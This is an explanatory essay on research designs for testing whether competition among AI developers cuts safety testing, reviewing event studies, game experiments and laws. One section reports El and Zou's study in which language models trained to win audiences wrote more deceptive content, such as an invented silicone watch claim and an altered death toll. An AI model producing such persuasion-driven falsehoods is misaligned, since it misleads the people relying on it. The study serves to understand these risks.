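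Share prices change every day, but a developer may finish a round of safety tests only every few months, which makes a rival's effect on testing harder to measure. A researcher could instead study tests that were already under way when a rival launched a model. They would first list the launches that took the industry by surprise. For each company that was testing a model at the time, they would compare the end date planned before the launch with the actual end date. They would then do the same for periods without a launch. If tests end two days early on average in those periods but nine days early after a rival's launch, the launch seems to have shortened testing by seven days.

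Launches by developers too far behind to be a competitive threat can serve as a check. If tests also end nine days early after those launches, the cause is probably something other than competition, such as a season in which every developer hurries to release.

The planned dates matter because companies choose when to launch. South may release its model early because it has heard that North is nearly finished. North's tests would then end shortly after South's launch even if South had no influence on them. Measuring from the dates in North's earlier plan avoids mistaking this timing for South's influence, provided North wrote the plan before it knew about the launch.

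A rival's launch can also change what a company believes about the danger. If South's model has been on sale for a week without harming anyone, North may decide that its own similar model needs less testing. Choi and colleagues describe this free-riding, which a simple event study would confuse with haste. To tell the two apart, the researcher could look for times when North got the same reassurance from a non-competitor, such as a university laboratory.

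### Comparing exposed and unexposed companies

Difference-in-differences adds a group of companies that the event should affect less. Suppose South launches a cheap coding assistant. Three of its rivals earn most of their money from coding tools, and three others earn most of theirs from other products. The table gives the average number of weeks that companies in each group spend testing a model.

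| | Before the launch | After the launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that sell coding tools | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Other companies | 8 | 7 | −1 |

The second group shows what would have happened anyway, perhaps because testing has become faster. Subtracting its change from that of the first group leaves −3, so the estimate is that competition from South cost three weeks of testing. The same calculation in the form of an equation is

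*Y*ᵢₜ = *α*ᵢ + *λ*ₜ + *β*(*E*ᵢ × *P*ₜ) + *ε*ᵢₜ.

*Y*ᵢₜ is the testing time of company *i* in period *t*. *α*ᵢ is the company's usual testing time, *λ*ₜ is whatever affects every company in that period, and *ε*ᵢₜ is everything else. *E*ᵢ is 1 for companies that sell coding tools and 0 for the others, and *P*ₜ is 1 after the launch and 0 before it. Their product is 1 only for exposed companies after the launch, so *β* is the effect of the launch, here −3.

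Companies differ a lot in how careful they usually are. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the safety terms in a model's documentation depend more on who developed the model than on how popular it is. Without *α*ᵢ, which accounts for these differences between companies, a researcher could mistake a habitually careful company for one under little competitive pressure.

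The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the launch. This assumption is doubtful in AI. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models and found that newer ones generally committed fewer safety violations. The violation rate fell steadily for Claude and GPT models, but less clearly for Gemini and Qwen. If some companies were already improving faster than others, *β* will partly measure that difference. The researcher can at least check whether the two groups moved in parallel for several periods before the launch.

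The launch may also put pressure on the companies in the second group, since they compete with South for staff and investors. If their one-week cut was also a response to South, the true effect on the coding companies is four weeks, and the comparison underestimates it by a quarter. If the launch caused every company to make the same cut, the comparison would give an estimate of zero.

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of computer security, comes closest to this design. It examines Project Glasswing, which gave selected firms access to the AI model Claude Mythos Preview. The firms used it to search their own code for flaws. Outside researchers who had been looking for flaws in the same code then faced a much stronger competitor, while those who worked on other firms' code didn't. The study measures how competition from software firms affected the number of flaws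 researchers found, so it provides no evidence on AI developers' safety effort.

Its method would still be useful for studying them. The study measures each researcher's exposure in an earlier period and leaves a gap before the months it compares, because somebody who has just found an unusually large number of flaws will probably find fewer next time, regardless of competition. An AI study would have the same problem if it classed companies as exposed based on unusually long testing just before the launch, since their testing times would probably shorten anyway.

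### Mutual influence or a common shock

In a race to the bottom, each company responds to the others. Economists describe these responses with reaction functions, which give one company's choice for each choice its rival might make. Suppose North tests for *N* = 6 + 0.5*S* weeks and South tests for *S* = 6 + 0.5*N* weeks. Both then test for 12 weeks. The slope of 0.5 means that each company cuts half a week of testing for every week its rival cuts.

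Suppose two competing companies each cut their testing from 12 weeks to 8. A new tool that saves each company two weeks could explain this if each also responds to the other's shorter testing, until both have cut four weeks. But a tool that saves four weeks would produce the same figures even if the companies ignored each other. No amount of data on how closely their testing times move together can tell these explanations apart.

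A researcher can separate them with an event that directly affects only South. Suppose many of South's testers resign and the 6 in its equation falls to 3. If the slopes are 0.5, South ends up testing for 8 weeks and North for 10. Dividing North's cut of two weeks by South's cut of four gives North's slope, 0.5. If North ignored South, it would still test for 12 weeks. The event must affect North only through South, so resignations caused by a general shortage of testers wouldn't work.

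A positive slope isn't enough to show a race to the bottom. North would also add half a week for every week South added, so the same slope could support a race to the top. The slope could also be negative, as in Choi and colleagues' model when one company's early release makes the other prefer to wait. The researcher would also have to show that the companies ended up below the level they would have chosen together.

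Bunched release dates are a real example of the problem. Qi predicts that rivals will release almost simultaneously, and counts four launches in November 2025 as the most striking confirmation. Qi says they came within six days, but the dates in the preprint run from 12 to 24 November. The prediction also doesn't clearly follow from the model. In Qi's main example, a company earns about 0.15 if it releases alongside its rival at time 0.38, but about 0.21 if it lets its rival go first and waits until time 2.40.

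Releases can also cluster because developers share a calendar. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu launched models around the Lunar New Year in 2026, when Chinese users spend the most time online. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released models in the same weeks. Developers may pick this season partly because they expect their rivals to, but they would choose similar dates because of the holiday even without that expectation.

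### Leaders and laggards

Comparing leaders with laggards is attractive because the theories make different predictions about them. Armstrong and colleagues predict that a leader becomes more careful as its lead grows, and *Safety Not Guaranteed* allows for reckless laggards. Qi predicts that the faster company hurries most, and that the follower can take its time once the leader has released.

Simply comparing leaders with laggards can't isolate the effect of competition, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Leaders usually have more money, more experienced testers and more dangerous models. A better design compares the same company when it was ahead and when it was behind. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) counts five developers that held the lead at some point between 2023 and 2026 (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), so the leader does change.

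Suppose North tests for ten weeks when it is well ahead and seven when it is level with South, while the other companies' average stays the same. That would fit Armstrong and colleagues' model. But the researcher has to measure the lead before the tests begin, because long tests shorten it. The researcher also has to find out how large North's managers thought the lead was, because a company that wrongly believes it is behind should act as if it is, whatever its benchmark scores.

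### Documents and testimony

In process tracing, a researcher reconstructs a single decision from the records and memories of the people who made it. To explain North's five-week cut, the researcher would establish when the managers learned of South's launch, when they changed the test plan, what reasons they gave at the time, and who objected. The evidence should differ depending on which explanation is true. If the tests were useless, there should be reports of tests that found nothing. If the managers thought the risk was small, there should be evidence that they said so before South's launch as well as after it.

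Some evidence can weaken the race theory much more than it can support it. If North's managers changed the plan before they had any idea that South was about to launch, the launch didn't cause the cut. If they already knew, that supports the theory only slightly, because managers usually know what their rivals are doing.

Other facts would strongly support the race theory but may be missing even if it is true. Suppose that, if the theory is right, there is a 30 per cent chance of finding a message that tells staff to skip the remaining tests because of South, and a 2 per cent chance if it is wrong. Finding the message would multiply the odds on the theory by 15. Managers often give such orders in person, so finding nothing would multiply the odds by only 0.71.

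Company policies can be evidence too. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* examines which developers' policies let them judge a model's risk relative to what competitors have done, instead of its total risk. A clause like this shows that a company has planned for its safeguards to depend on its rivals. A researcher would still need to find out whether any company had used it.

Qi cites the "Code Red" of December 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved resources to answer Google's latest model. This shows that OpenAI reacted to a rival, but by Qi's account the resources came from other planned products, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI cut its safety effort. Qi also mentions employees who asked for delays and were overruled. That is closer to the evidence that would support the theory, but Qi gives no names or dates that would let anyone trace the decision.

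Interviews also have weaknesses. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about whether companies would release systems able to automate AI research. In ten interviews, the researchers cited the need for revenue and investment. One said that companies want to beat each other and that they have to raise another $20 billion every year. A company without rivals would also need money, so this answer mixes two causes that a study of competition has to separate. People may also blame competition because it sounds better than admitting that they didn't care, so records from before a decision became controversial are better evidence than later recollections.

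### Forecasts registered in advance

Registering forecasts in advance stops a researcher from choosing an explanation after the fact. The researcher publishes a list of companies, the measure of safety effort, the events that count as a rise in competitive pressure, and the period within which a response counts. Supporters of different theories then estimate the probability that each company will respond.

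Suppose the race theory gives an exposed company an 80 per cent chance of cutting its tests, and a rival theory gives it 50 per cent. A common way to score a forecast is to count a cut as 1 and no cut as 0, then square the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better. If 80 per cent of exposed companies cut their tests, the race theory averages 0.16 and its rival 0.25. If only half do, the race theory averages 0.34 and its rival still averages 0.25.

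Most of the events that Qi counts as confirmation had already happened when the preprint appeared in March 2026. Some of Qi's predictions could still be registered in advance, such as the prediction that a company will wait longer to release a model that is far better than its rivals' than one that is only slightly better. Forecasts alone can't show that competition caused a cut in safety, but they can be combined with any of the other designs.

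### Six companies and twenty assignments

All of these designs suffer from the small number of leading developers. Suppose a researcher studies six companies, and a rival's launch exposes three of them to more competition. If the launch had no effect, any three of the six would have been equally likely to show the largest cuts. There are

6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

ways to choose three companies from six. Even if the three exposed companies make the three largest cuts, that result had a 1 in 20 chance of occurring by luck. The lowest possible one-sided *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this favourable to the theory if there is no effect, is therefore 0.05. If the researcher would also have counted unusually small cuts as a finding, it is 0.10.

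One company slightly out of order is enough to miss this limit. Suppose the exposed companies change their testing time by −9, −6 and −1 days, and the others by −2, +1 and +2. The exposed companies' total is −16. Of the 20 possible sets of three companies, only one has a lower total (−9, −6 and −2), so the *p*-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

The study would probably miss even a large effect. Suppose each of the three exposed companies has an 80 per cent chance of cutting its tests, and each of the other three has a 20 per cent chance. The researcher gets a p-value of 0.05 only if all three exposed companies cut their tests and none of the others do, which has a probability of 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 per cent.

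*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* counts eight developers at or near the frontier between 2023 and 2026. If four of the eight are exposed, there are 70 possible ways to assign exposure, so the lowest possible *p*-value is 0.014. Zhu had the same problem when comparing eight framework revisions. Companies had explained three of them in prose and five in itemised lists, which gives 56 possible assignments. The prose accounts did not identify 70 per cent of the changes and the lists did not identify 61 per cent, but the *p*-value for the difference was 0.13. Economists who studied biologists racing to publish protein structures had an easier task because they could compare thousands of projects.

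Studying more launches helps less when the same companies are exposed each time, and companies that sell coding tools in March still sell them in June. If those companies have something else in common, such as impatient investors, it will bias both results in the same way. Two launches would allow 400 assignments and a lowest *p*-value of 0.0025 only if the exposed companies were chosen at random each time.

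### What disclosure and audit laws could add

New laws will give researchers better data, but they won't add many companies to study. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 1 January 2028, those with over $500 million in revenue must have an independent auditor check every year whether they follow their own safety framework. The public will see redacted summaries, and the state's emergency agency and attorney general will receive the full reports, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

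The audits will let researchers compare a company with itself from one year to the next, but not before 2029, when there will be two audits to compare. Comparing companies with each other will be harder because each promises something different. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes converting the companies' varied thresholds into common minimum levels that an auditor could check. Auditors may also differ in strictness. According to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), the industry group TechNet complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations".

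New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents. Researchers could use the dates of these documents and reports in event studies, to check whether companies weaken their frameworks or report more incidents in the months after a rival's launch. An increase in reports could also mean that a company had become more honest, so researchers would need audits to interpret it.

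The state laws leave few uncovered companies for comparison. New York originally defined large developers by computing power, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the state switched to California's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois uses the same threshold. All three laws also apply to developers based elsewhere if people in the state can use their models, so they cover almost every leading developer.

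Comparing a developer that earns 490 million dollars with one that earns 510 million would measure the effect of the law, not of competition, since the two should be alike except in how the law treats them. The comparison would also be hard to make, because the best-known developers earn far more than that and most start-ups far less. A company close to the threshold could also delay some sales until January to stay under it. According to projections that Mondaq cites, the number of models above 10²⁶ operations should rise from a handful to about 30 in 2027 and over 200 by 2030, but many of them will come from the same few companies.

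The European Union sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations for models that it presumes to pose systemic risks. By mid-2025, more than 30 models from 12 developers had passed it, according to an Epoch AI count cited by Qi. Developers must evaluate these models, try to make them misbehave and report serious incidents. Those that signed the EU's code of practice must also send the AI Office each change to their framework within five business days. The EU has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026, so researchers could compare the same developer before and after that date. They could also compare developers that have models above the threshold with those that don't.

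Like any common shock, the law reached every large developer at once, which weakens a before-and-after comparison of this kind. Zhu compared three framework revisions from before California's law took effect in January 2026 with five from after it. The share of changes that companies' accounts failed to identify rose from 60 to 67 per cent, but Zhu says that so few cases can't support a causal claim. The date a law takes effect can also be uncertain. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 2027 as the start of the state's whistleblower rules, while the National Law Review gives 2028.

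Embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside a company, could record information that an event study needs but the laws don't require: when the company planned to end each test, when the test actually ended, and who made the decision. Testers who come in only before a release see much less. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that they often have little time, and that with three weeks or less they usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones.

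If only some companies admit embedded evaluators, those under the least pressure may be the most willing. Comparing them with the rest would make the evaluators look more effective than they are. A more informative design would compare months when a rival has just launched with months when none has, within each company that has evaluators. The evaluators would have to be free to publish the dates even when the company would prefer to keep them private.

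## What have behavioural and simulated experiments found?

Researchers can't randomly assign AI companies to face more or less competition, but they can do this with volunteers playing a game. They can recruit hundreds of players instead of studying six companies, and they know exactly what each player stands to gain because they set the payoffs. How far the results apply to AI companies depends on which conditions the researchers varied and how closely the game resembles a real race.

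### A race for a two-pound prize

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, asked pairs of strangers to act as rival companies in a technology race. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the rival did. From the fifth round onwards, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

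Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 per cent, for example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything. The maximum was 10 per cent for some pairs, 60 for others and 90 for the rest, and the rules were otherwise the same.

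Players received £2 for about 20 minutes and could earn up to £5 more. Of the 471 people who signed up, 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Han received funding for the work from the Future of Life Institute, which also publishes the AI Safety Index.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the predictions that players would choose Safe more often at 90 per cent than at 60, and that a player's attitude to gambling would affect how often they chose Unsafe. Neither prediction came true. The table shows what each player could expect to earn from some simple strategies, and how often players chose Unsafe after the first round.

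| | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Safe against always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Actual share of Unsafe choices | 64% | 56% | 56% |

Two players who always choose Unsafe expect to earn four times as much when the risk is 60 per cent as when it is 90 per cent, yet real players chose Unsafe equally often in both groups. They may not have paid much attention to the risk. Fernández Domingos and Han also fitted an evolutionary model of the kind Han had used before. In the best-fitting version, people respond very weakly to earnings. Someone who compares their strategy with one that earns 50 units more switches to it 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent of the time when both strategies earn the same.

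The pairs who faced a 10 per cent risk earned more if both always chose Unsafe than if both always chose Safe, so they weren't in a trap. At 60 and 90 per cent, both players do better if both always choose Safe. A player can't gain by always choosing Unsafe against a rival who always chooses Safe, but can gain by choosing it once. In a nine-round race with a 60 per cent maximum, a player who does this finishes half a step ahead, wins the whole prize with a setback risk of only 6.7 per cent, and expects about 103 units instead of 59. Armstrong and colleagues describe the same temptation to undercut a rival slightly.

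Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent risk group after the earlier players behaved differently from what their model predicted, and its pairs played months later. About 69 per cent of the players in that group were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent risk group and 43 per cent in the 90 per cent group. The higher rate of Unsafe choices at 10 per cent risk was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that controlled for nationality and the course of the race.

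### Copying a rival and falling behind

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. Patterns found this way are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because anyone who checks for enough patterns will find some by chance.

Players tended to copy their rivals. In the fullest model, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe (a coefficient of 0.607). In a simpler model that averages over all situations, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 2.3 times as high after a rival's Unsafe choice. At that ratio, a player who chooses Unsafe 50 per cent of the time after a rival's Safe choice would choose it 70 per cent of the time after an Unsafe one.

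A race to the bottom needs players to respond to each other in this way, but a response of this size would not take them to the bottom. Suppose something raises both players' chance of choosing Unsafe by 10 percentage points, and each player's chance then rises by a further 0.2 points for every point the other's rises. The total rise for each player is 10/(1 − 0.2), or 12.5 points. The same response could also spread caution, as with North and South's testing times.

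The copying looks weaker in Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis (coefficient 0.282, *p* = 0.057). This analysis lets each pair have its own usual level of Unsafe play, so part of the effect in the other models may come from pairs in which both players happened to favour Unsafe. The estimate may be too low, though, because copying in early rounds can itself raise a pair's usual level. People also copy each other's last move in ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemmas, as Fernández Domingos and Han point out, so the copying isn't specific to races.

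The evidence for the claim in the title, that falling behind makes players less safe, is weaker still. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, *p* = 0.048). Leaving first-round choices out of the model raises the *p*-value to 0.113. After a round in which a player had chosen Unsafe, being further ahead goes with slightly more Unsafe play. Unsafe choices also put players ahead, so it is hard to tell which causes which. These results give some support to Armstrong and colleagues' prediction that a larger lead makes the leader more careful, but only when both players have just chosen Safe.

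An older experiment, Zizzo's *Racing with uncertainty* (2002), also found that leads did not always affect investment as theory predicts. It tested an economic model of a multi-stage patent race in which players decide how much to invest and safety plays no part. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind, and a widening gap did not make the race resemble a monopoly. Tied players invested more near the end, but investment generally rose with progress, so being tied may not have been the reason. Zizzo concluded that the evidence gave the theory only limited support.

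If people respond unpredictably to a lead even in a game with known payoffs, a study of companies that finds no response to a shrinking lead will be hard to interpret. The study could find this even if competition lowers safety, because the models may be wrong about how people react to leads.

### The comparison the race experiment lacks

Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment can't show whether competition lowers safety, because every player had a rival and gained the same advantage from an Unsafe step. They list this among its limitations. Players chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, but they might have done the same without a rival, since Unsafe also paid more in each round.

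The experiment could fill this gap by varying how the game picks a winner. Researchers could set the maximum risk at 60 per cent for everyone and randomly assign pairs to one of three groups. In the first group, a coin toss would decide the race, so extra steps wouldn't help. In the second, each half-step of lead would add 10 percentage points to the chance of winning. In the third, the player who is ahead would always win, as in the original. The prize and the number of rivals would be the same in all three groups, so only competitive pressure would differ. The researchers would also have to stop one player's choice from affecting the other's earnings in each round, for instance by always paying 0.8 for Safe and 2.2 for Unsafe.

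In a nine-round race decided by a coin toss, choosing Unsafe once earns 1.4 units but costs about 3.6 in expected losses from a setback, so a player who cares only about money should always choose Safe. If players in the coin-toss group still chose Unsafe half the time, competition would explain little of the risk-taking in the original experiment. If they chose it 20 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent when the leader always wins, competition would account for 36 percentage points of the risk-taking. An 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of only 8 points would require about 135 players in each group, and might require up to twice as many because the players in a pair influence each other.

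The same game could test whether players are in a trap. Halfway through, the researchers could let each pair vote on a rule that requires both players to choose Safe from then on. Players at 60 per cent risk are in a trap if they vote for the rule but choose Unsafe without it, and aren't if they vote against it. Players at 10 per cent risk have good reason to vote against the rule, since they earn more when both always choose Unsafe.

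The original game also leaves out harm to anyone but the winner, who could lose up to a few pounds in a setback. Researchers could make the setback take money from a third person who isn't playing, and then check whether players are less careful with that person's money when they compete than when they play alone.

### Guessing before someone else does

Another experiment did vary competition, although its players were imitating scientists. In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019), students at Arizona State University saw a grid of 25 black tiles, each hiding yellow or blue, and had to guess which colour was more common. They could uncover one tile per second for as long as they liked before guessing. They earned 15 cents for a correct guess and lost 15 cents for a wrong one.

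Some students played alone for 20 minutes. Others competed against the recorded guesses of a student who had played alone earlier. If the earlier student had guessed correctly and sooner, the new player got nothing for that grid, which scientists call being scooped.

Competition made students uncover fewer tiles and guess less accurately. This is better evidence than an exploratory pattern because the journal reviewed and approved the plan before Tiokhin and Derex ran the main experiment. They had also decided in advance to count a drop in uncovered tiles as confirmation only if all plausible values for the size of the drop were greater than 1.22 tiles.

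In another version, students had to solve a sum before uncovering each tile. Competition could therefore make them work faster instead of uncovering fewer tiles, just as an AI company under pressure could speed up its tests without dropping any. Tiokhin and Derex found no evidence that students solved the sums faster, but the results were too imprecise to rule it out.

A player facing a hasty rival can sometimes do better by waiting. Suppose a player can guess first and be right 75 per cent of the time, or wait and be right 95 per cent of the time. Guessing first earns 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points on average. Waiting earns 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 points on average, but only if the rival has guessed wrongly, so against a rival who is right 90 per cent of the time it is worth only 0.09. If the rival guesses without uncovering any tiles, the player can guess first only by guessing blindly too, which earns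 nothing on average, while waiting is worth 0.45. The player is then better off waiting, much as Choi and colleagues' companies may prefer to let a rival go first. A careful rival therefore gives a player more reason to hurry than a reckless one does.

The two groups differed in more than competition. Students who played alone had to stay for 20 minutes, so guessing quickly let them attempt more grids. Students who competed had a fixed set of grids, so guessing quickly let them finish earlier. Each group therefore had its own reason to guess quickly, and the experiment can't show which reason was stronger. Tiokhin and Derex also didn't assign students at random, but put them in the competing group whenever an earlier student was available as a rival. Because the rival was a recording and could not respond, the experiment shows that competition can make one person less careful, but not that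 two people will make each other less careful.

*Decisions from experience competitive search and choice in kind and wicked environments* reports a similar effect in a sampling game with 277 people. Players who searched alone took an average of 14 samples before choosing, compared with 4 for those under competitive pressure. The competing players made worse choices overall, but taking few samples may still have been sensible, because anyone who kept sampling risked letting someone else choose first, and North and South faced a similar risk.

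Standards can also fall when nobody deliberately cuts them. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2019), in *Competition for priority and the cultural evolution of research strategies*, simulated scientists who race to be first with a statistically significant result. Large samples make a study more reliable but take longer to collect. Over time, the simulated population evolved towards small samples through the process of selection that Alexander describes.

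### Language models that compete for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training language models to win over an audience makes them less honest. Two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played 20 customers, voters or readers, who each chose between two messages. El and Zou then trained each model to write more like the messages most of the audience preferred. In another version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

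The models then wrote messages about products, candidates and stories that had not appeared in the training, and OpenAI's GPT-4o checked these messages for misleading or harmful content. The table shows the percentage it flagged. The figures after training give the range across the two training methods.

| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented product | 0.9 | 1.3–1.4 | 2.3 | 2.4–2.6 |
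| Populist campaign message | 26.7 | 29.9–30.0 | 23.0 | 24.5–25.0 |
| False claims in campaign message | 5.7 | 7.0–7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Post encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6 | 1.7–1.9 | 1.0 | 1.2–1.4 |
| False claims in social media post | 1.7 | 4.0–4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5–6.6 |

The problem became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem, even though the models were told to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The silicone claim fits Alexander's prediction about qualities that buyers can't see, since a shopper could not have checked the material from the advertisement.

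The effects are smaller than they appear from the headline figures. The abstract reports a 188.6 per cent increase in disinformation on social media, but this was a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of Qwen's posts. Llama wrote a smaller share of false posts after the same training, even though its posts also became more popular with the simulated readers.

The abstract also appears to combine results from different training runs. It reports a 6.3 per cent increase in sales together with a 14 per cent increase in deceptive marketing, but in the detailed results Llama's sales gain came from one training method and its increase in deception from the other. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in false and populist messages. The link between success and dishonesty is weak in places. After one kind of training, Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products 57 per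 cent more often but sold almost no better, winning 50.08 per cent of contests against the untrained model's pitches.

El and Zou checked part of the result with people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 per cent. This suggests that training made the descriptions more persuasive to people as well as to simulated customers, but it doesn't show that false claims caused the gain.

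The experiment mainly compares trained models with untrained ones and doesn't vary the degree of competition. The two messages in training were alternative drafts about the same product, like two slogans a monopolist might test on its customers. The experiment therefore shows a danger of training a model to please an audience, with or without rivals. To measure the effect of competition, researchers could train one copy of a model on whether customers buy from a single seller, another on which of two sellers they choose, and a third on which of ten. A fourth copy, trained on randomly picked drafts, would show how much of the dishonesty comes from the extra training itself.

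### Role-playing a race between states and companies

Role-play lets researchers study choices that a simple game leaves out, such as spying, bargaining and breaking treaties. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes an early version of the game Intelligence Rising and presents role-play as a way to predict a possible future. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 sessions held between September 2020 and July 2024.

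Four teams take the roles of two governments, usually those of the United States and China, and two technology companies. Each turn, every team decides what research to do and takes up to two other actions before learning what the others have chosen. Teams can keep their plans secret. A facilitator decides what happens as a result, and at the end a dice roll usually determines whether the most powerful AI systems are safe.

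When all research was public, the company teams almost always raced. They often stressed safety when talking to governments but gave it low priority in their own work. Some signed agreements to slow down but secretly broke them, and teams usually cooperated only when governments forced them to. Several teams often finished their systems on the same turn. In some games, the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system, a danger that the models of safety effort leave out.

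These results hardly test the race theory. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game to make companies race ahead unless governments step in, so a race between the teams is little evidence that real companies race.

The evidence also comes from only three facilitators, who ran the sessions, helped design the game and co-wrote the report on it. They relied mainly on memory and had written records for 17 of the 43 sessions. Most sessions included people who worked on AI or were training to, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members are often worried about AI risk. So many players may have arrived expecting a race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these biases and describe the game as mainly a teaching tool.

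Designers of war games sometimes run the same scenario under different conditions to see how decisions change. Intelligence Rising could do this by telling the company teams in half of the sessions, chosen at random, that coming second is worth nearly as much as coming first. Observers who didn't know which teams had been told this could then measure how much research each team devoted to safety. All four models compared earlier predict more safety when coming first matters less.

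### From players to companies

Even a well-designed game leaves out much of what affects a company's choices. Fernández Domingos and Han's players decided alone and had at most two minutes for each choice. At an AI company, safety staff and lawyers can object to a decision, while investors and sales staff may press for an earlier release. It's unclear whether these people together make a company more careful than a single player. The larger prize could also make a company either more or less careful. A player may take a risk for fun when the prize is £2, but a company competing for billions has more to gain by winning and more to lose from a failure.

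Differences in information matter more for the evidence on copying. Each player could see the rival's last choice and accumulated risk. Real companies see when a rival releases a model but rarely see how thoroughly it tested the model. They can't copy a cut in testing they don't know about, though they may respond to one they imagine. The game also labelled the choices SAFE and UNSAFE, whereas a manager who drops a test may believe it was useless.

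The players were also anonymous and would probably never meet again, so they had no reputation to protect. AI companies face customers, courts and regulators, and they meet the same rivals year after year. This may make companies more cautious than the players were, but under the folk theorem, rivals who meet repeatedly can settle on almost any level of care.

Recruiting staff from AI companies would help with only some of these problems. People from AI companies took part in four of the Intelligence Rising sessions, but they were playing roles and could not lose their jobs over a mistake in the game. Researchers could use language models to simulate thousands of players cheaply, but the models were trained on texts about arms races and prisoner's dilemmas and may simply reproduce the behaviour those texts describe. El and Zou note that simulated people can misrepresent real ones.

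The direction of an effect is more likely to carry over to companies than its size. If competition reduces checking among students, adults recruited online and professional testers, it is more likely to do so in companies, but nobody could calculate from those results how many days of testing a company would drop. Tiokhin and Derex's result is one of the easiest to check outside the laboratory, because real scientists compete to publish first and other scientists can judge the quality of their work.

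## What have tests in other industries and in science found?

Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins, and they often race to publish a shape before another laboratory does. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses this field to test whether competition makes scientists less careful. It is the closest completed study to the test that the claim about AI needs. It covers thousands of projects, estimates how much competition each one was likely to attract, and uses quality scores that the scientists could not manipulate.

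### Why a possible rival shortens the work

In Hill and Stein's model, two scientists may be working on the same problem. Each decides how much to spend on starting the project, which affects her chance of success, and then how long to work on it before publishing. More work improves the result, but by less each year. The first to publish gets more credit than the second. Neither knows whether or when the other started.

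An example with invented numbers shows how they choose. After *m* years of work, a result reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−*m*) of its possible quality, and its value falls by about 10 per cent for each year of delay, as in Qi's example of AI releases. A rival exists with probability *g*. If there is one, she is equally likely to have started at any time from a year earlier to a year later. The second to publish gets a fraction *k* of the credit the first gets.

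Suppose both plan to work for *m* years, and one of them works slightly longer, by *ε* years. Quality rises by a proportion *ε*/(e^*m* − 1), and the delay costs a proportion 0.1*ε*. The extra time also gives a rival, if there is one, an additional chance of *ε*/2 of publishing first. That lowers the scientist's expected credit by *g*(1 − *k*)*ε*/2, from a starting level of 1 − *g*(1 − *k*)/2. Gains and losses balance when

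1/(e^*m* − 1) = 0.1 + *g*(1 − *k*)/[2 − *g*(1 − *k*)].

| Chance of a rival | Credit for coming second | Years of work | Quality reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.40 | 91% |
| 50% | 80% of the winner's | 2.02 | 87% |
| 100% | 80% of the winner's | 1.75 | 83% |
| 100% | Nothing | 0.65 | 48% |

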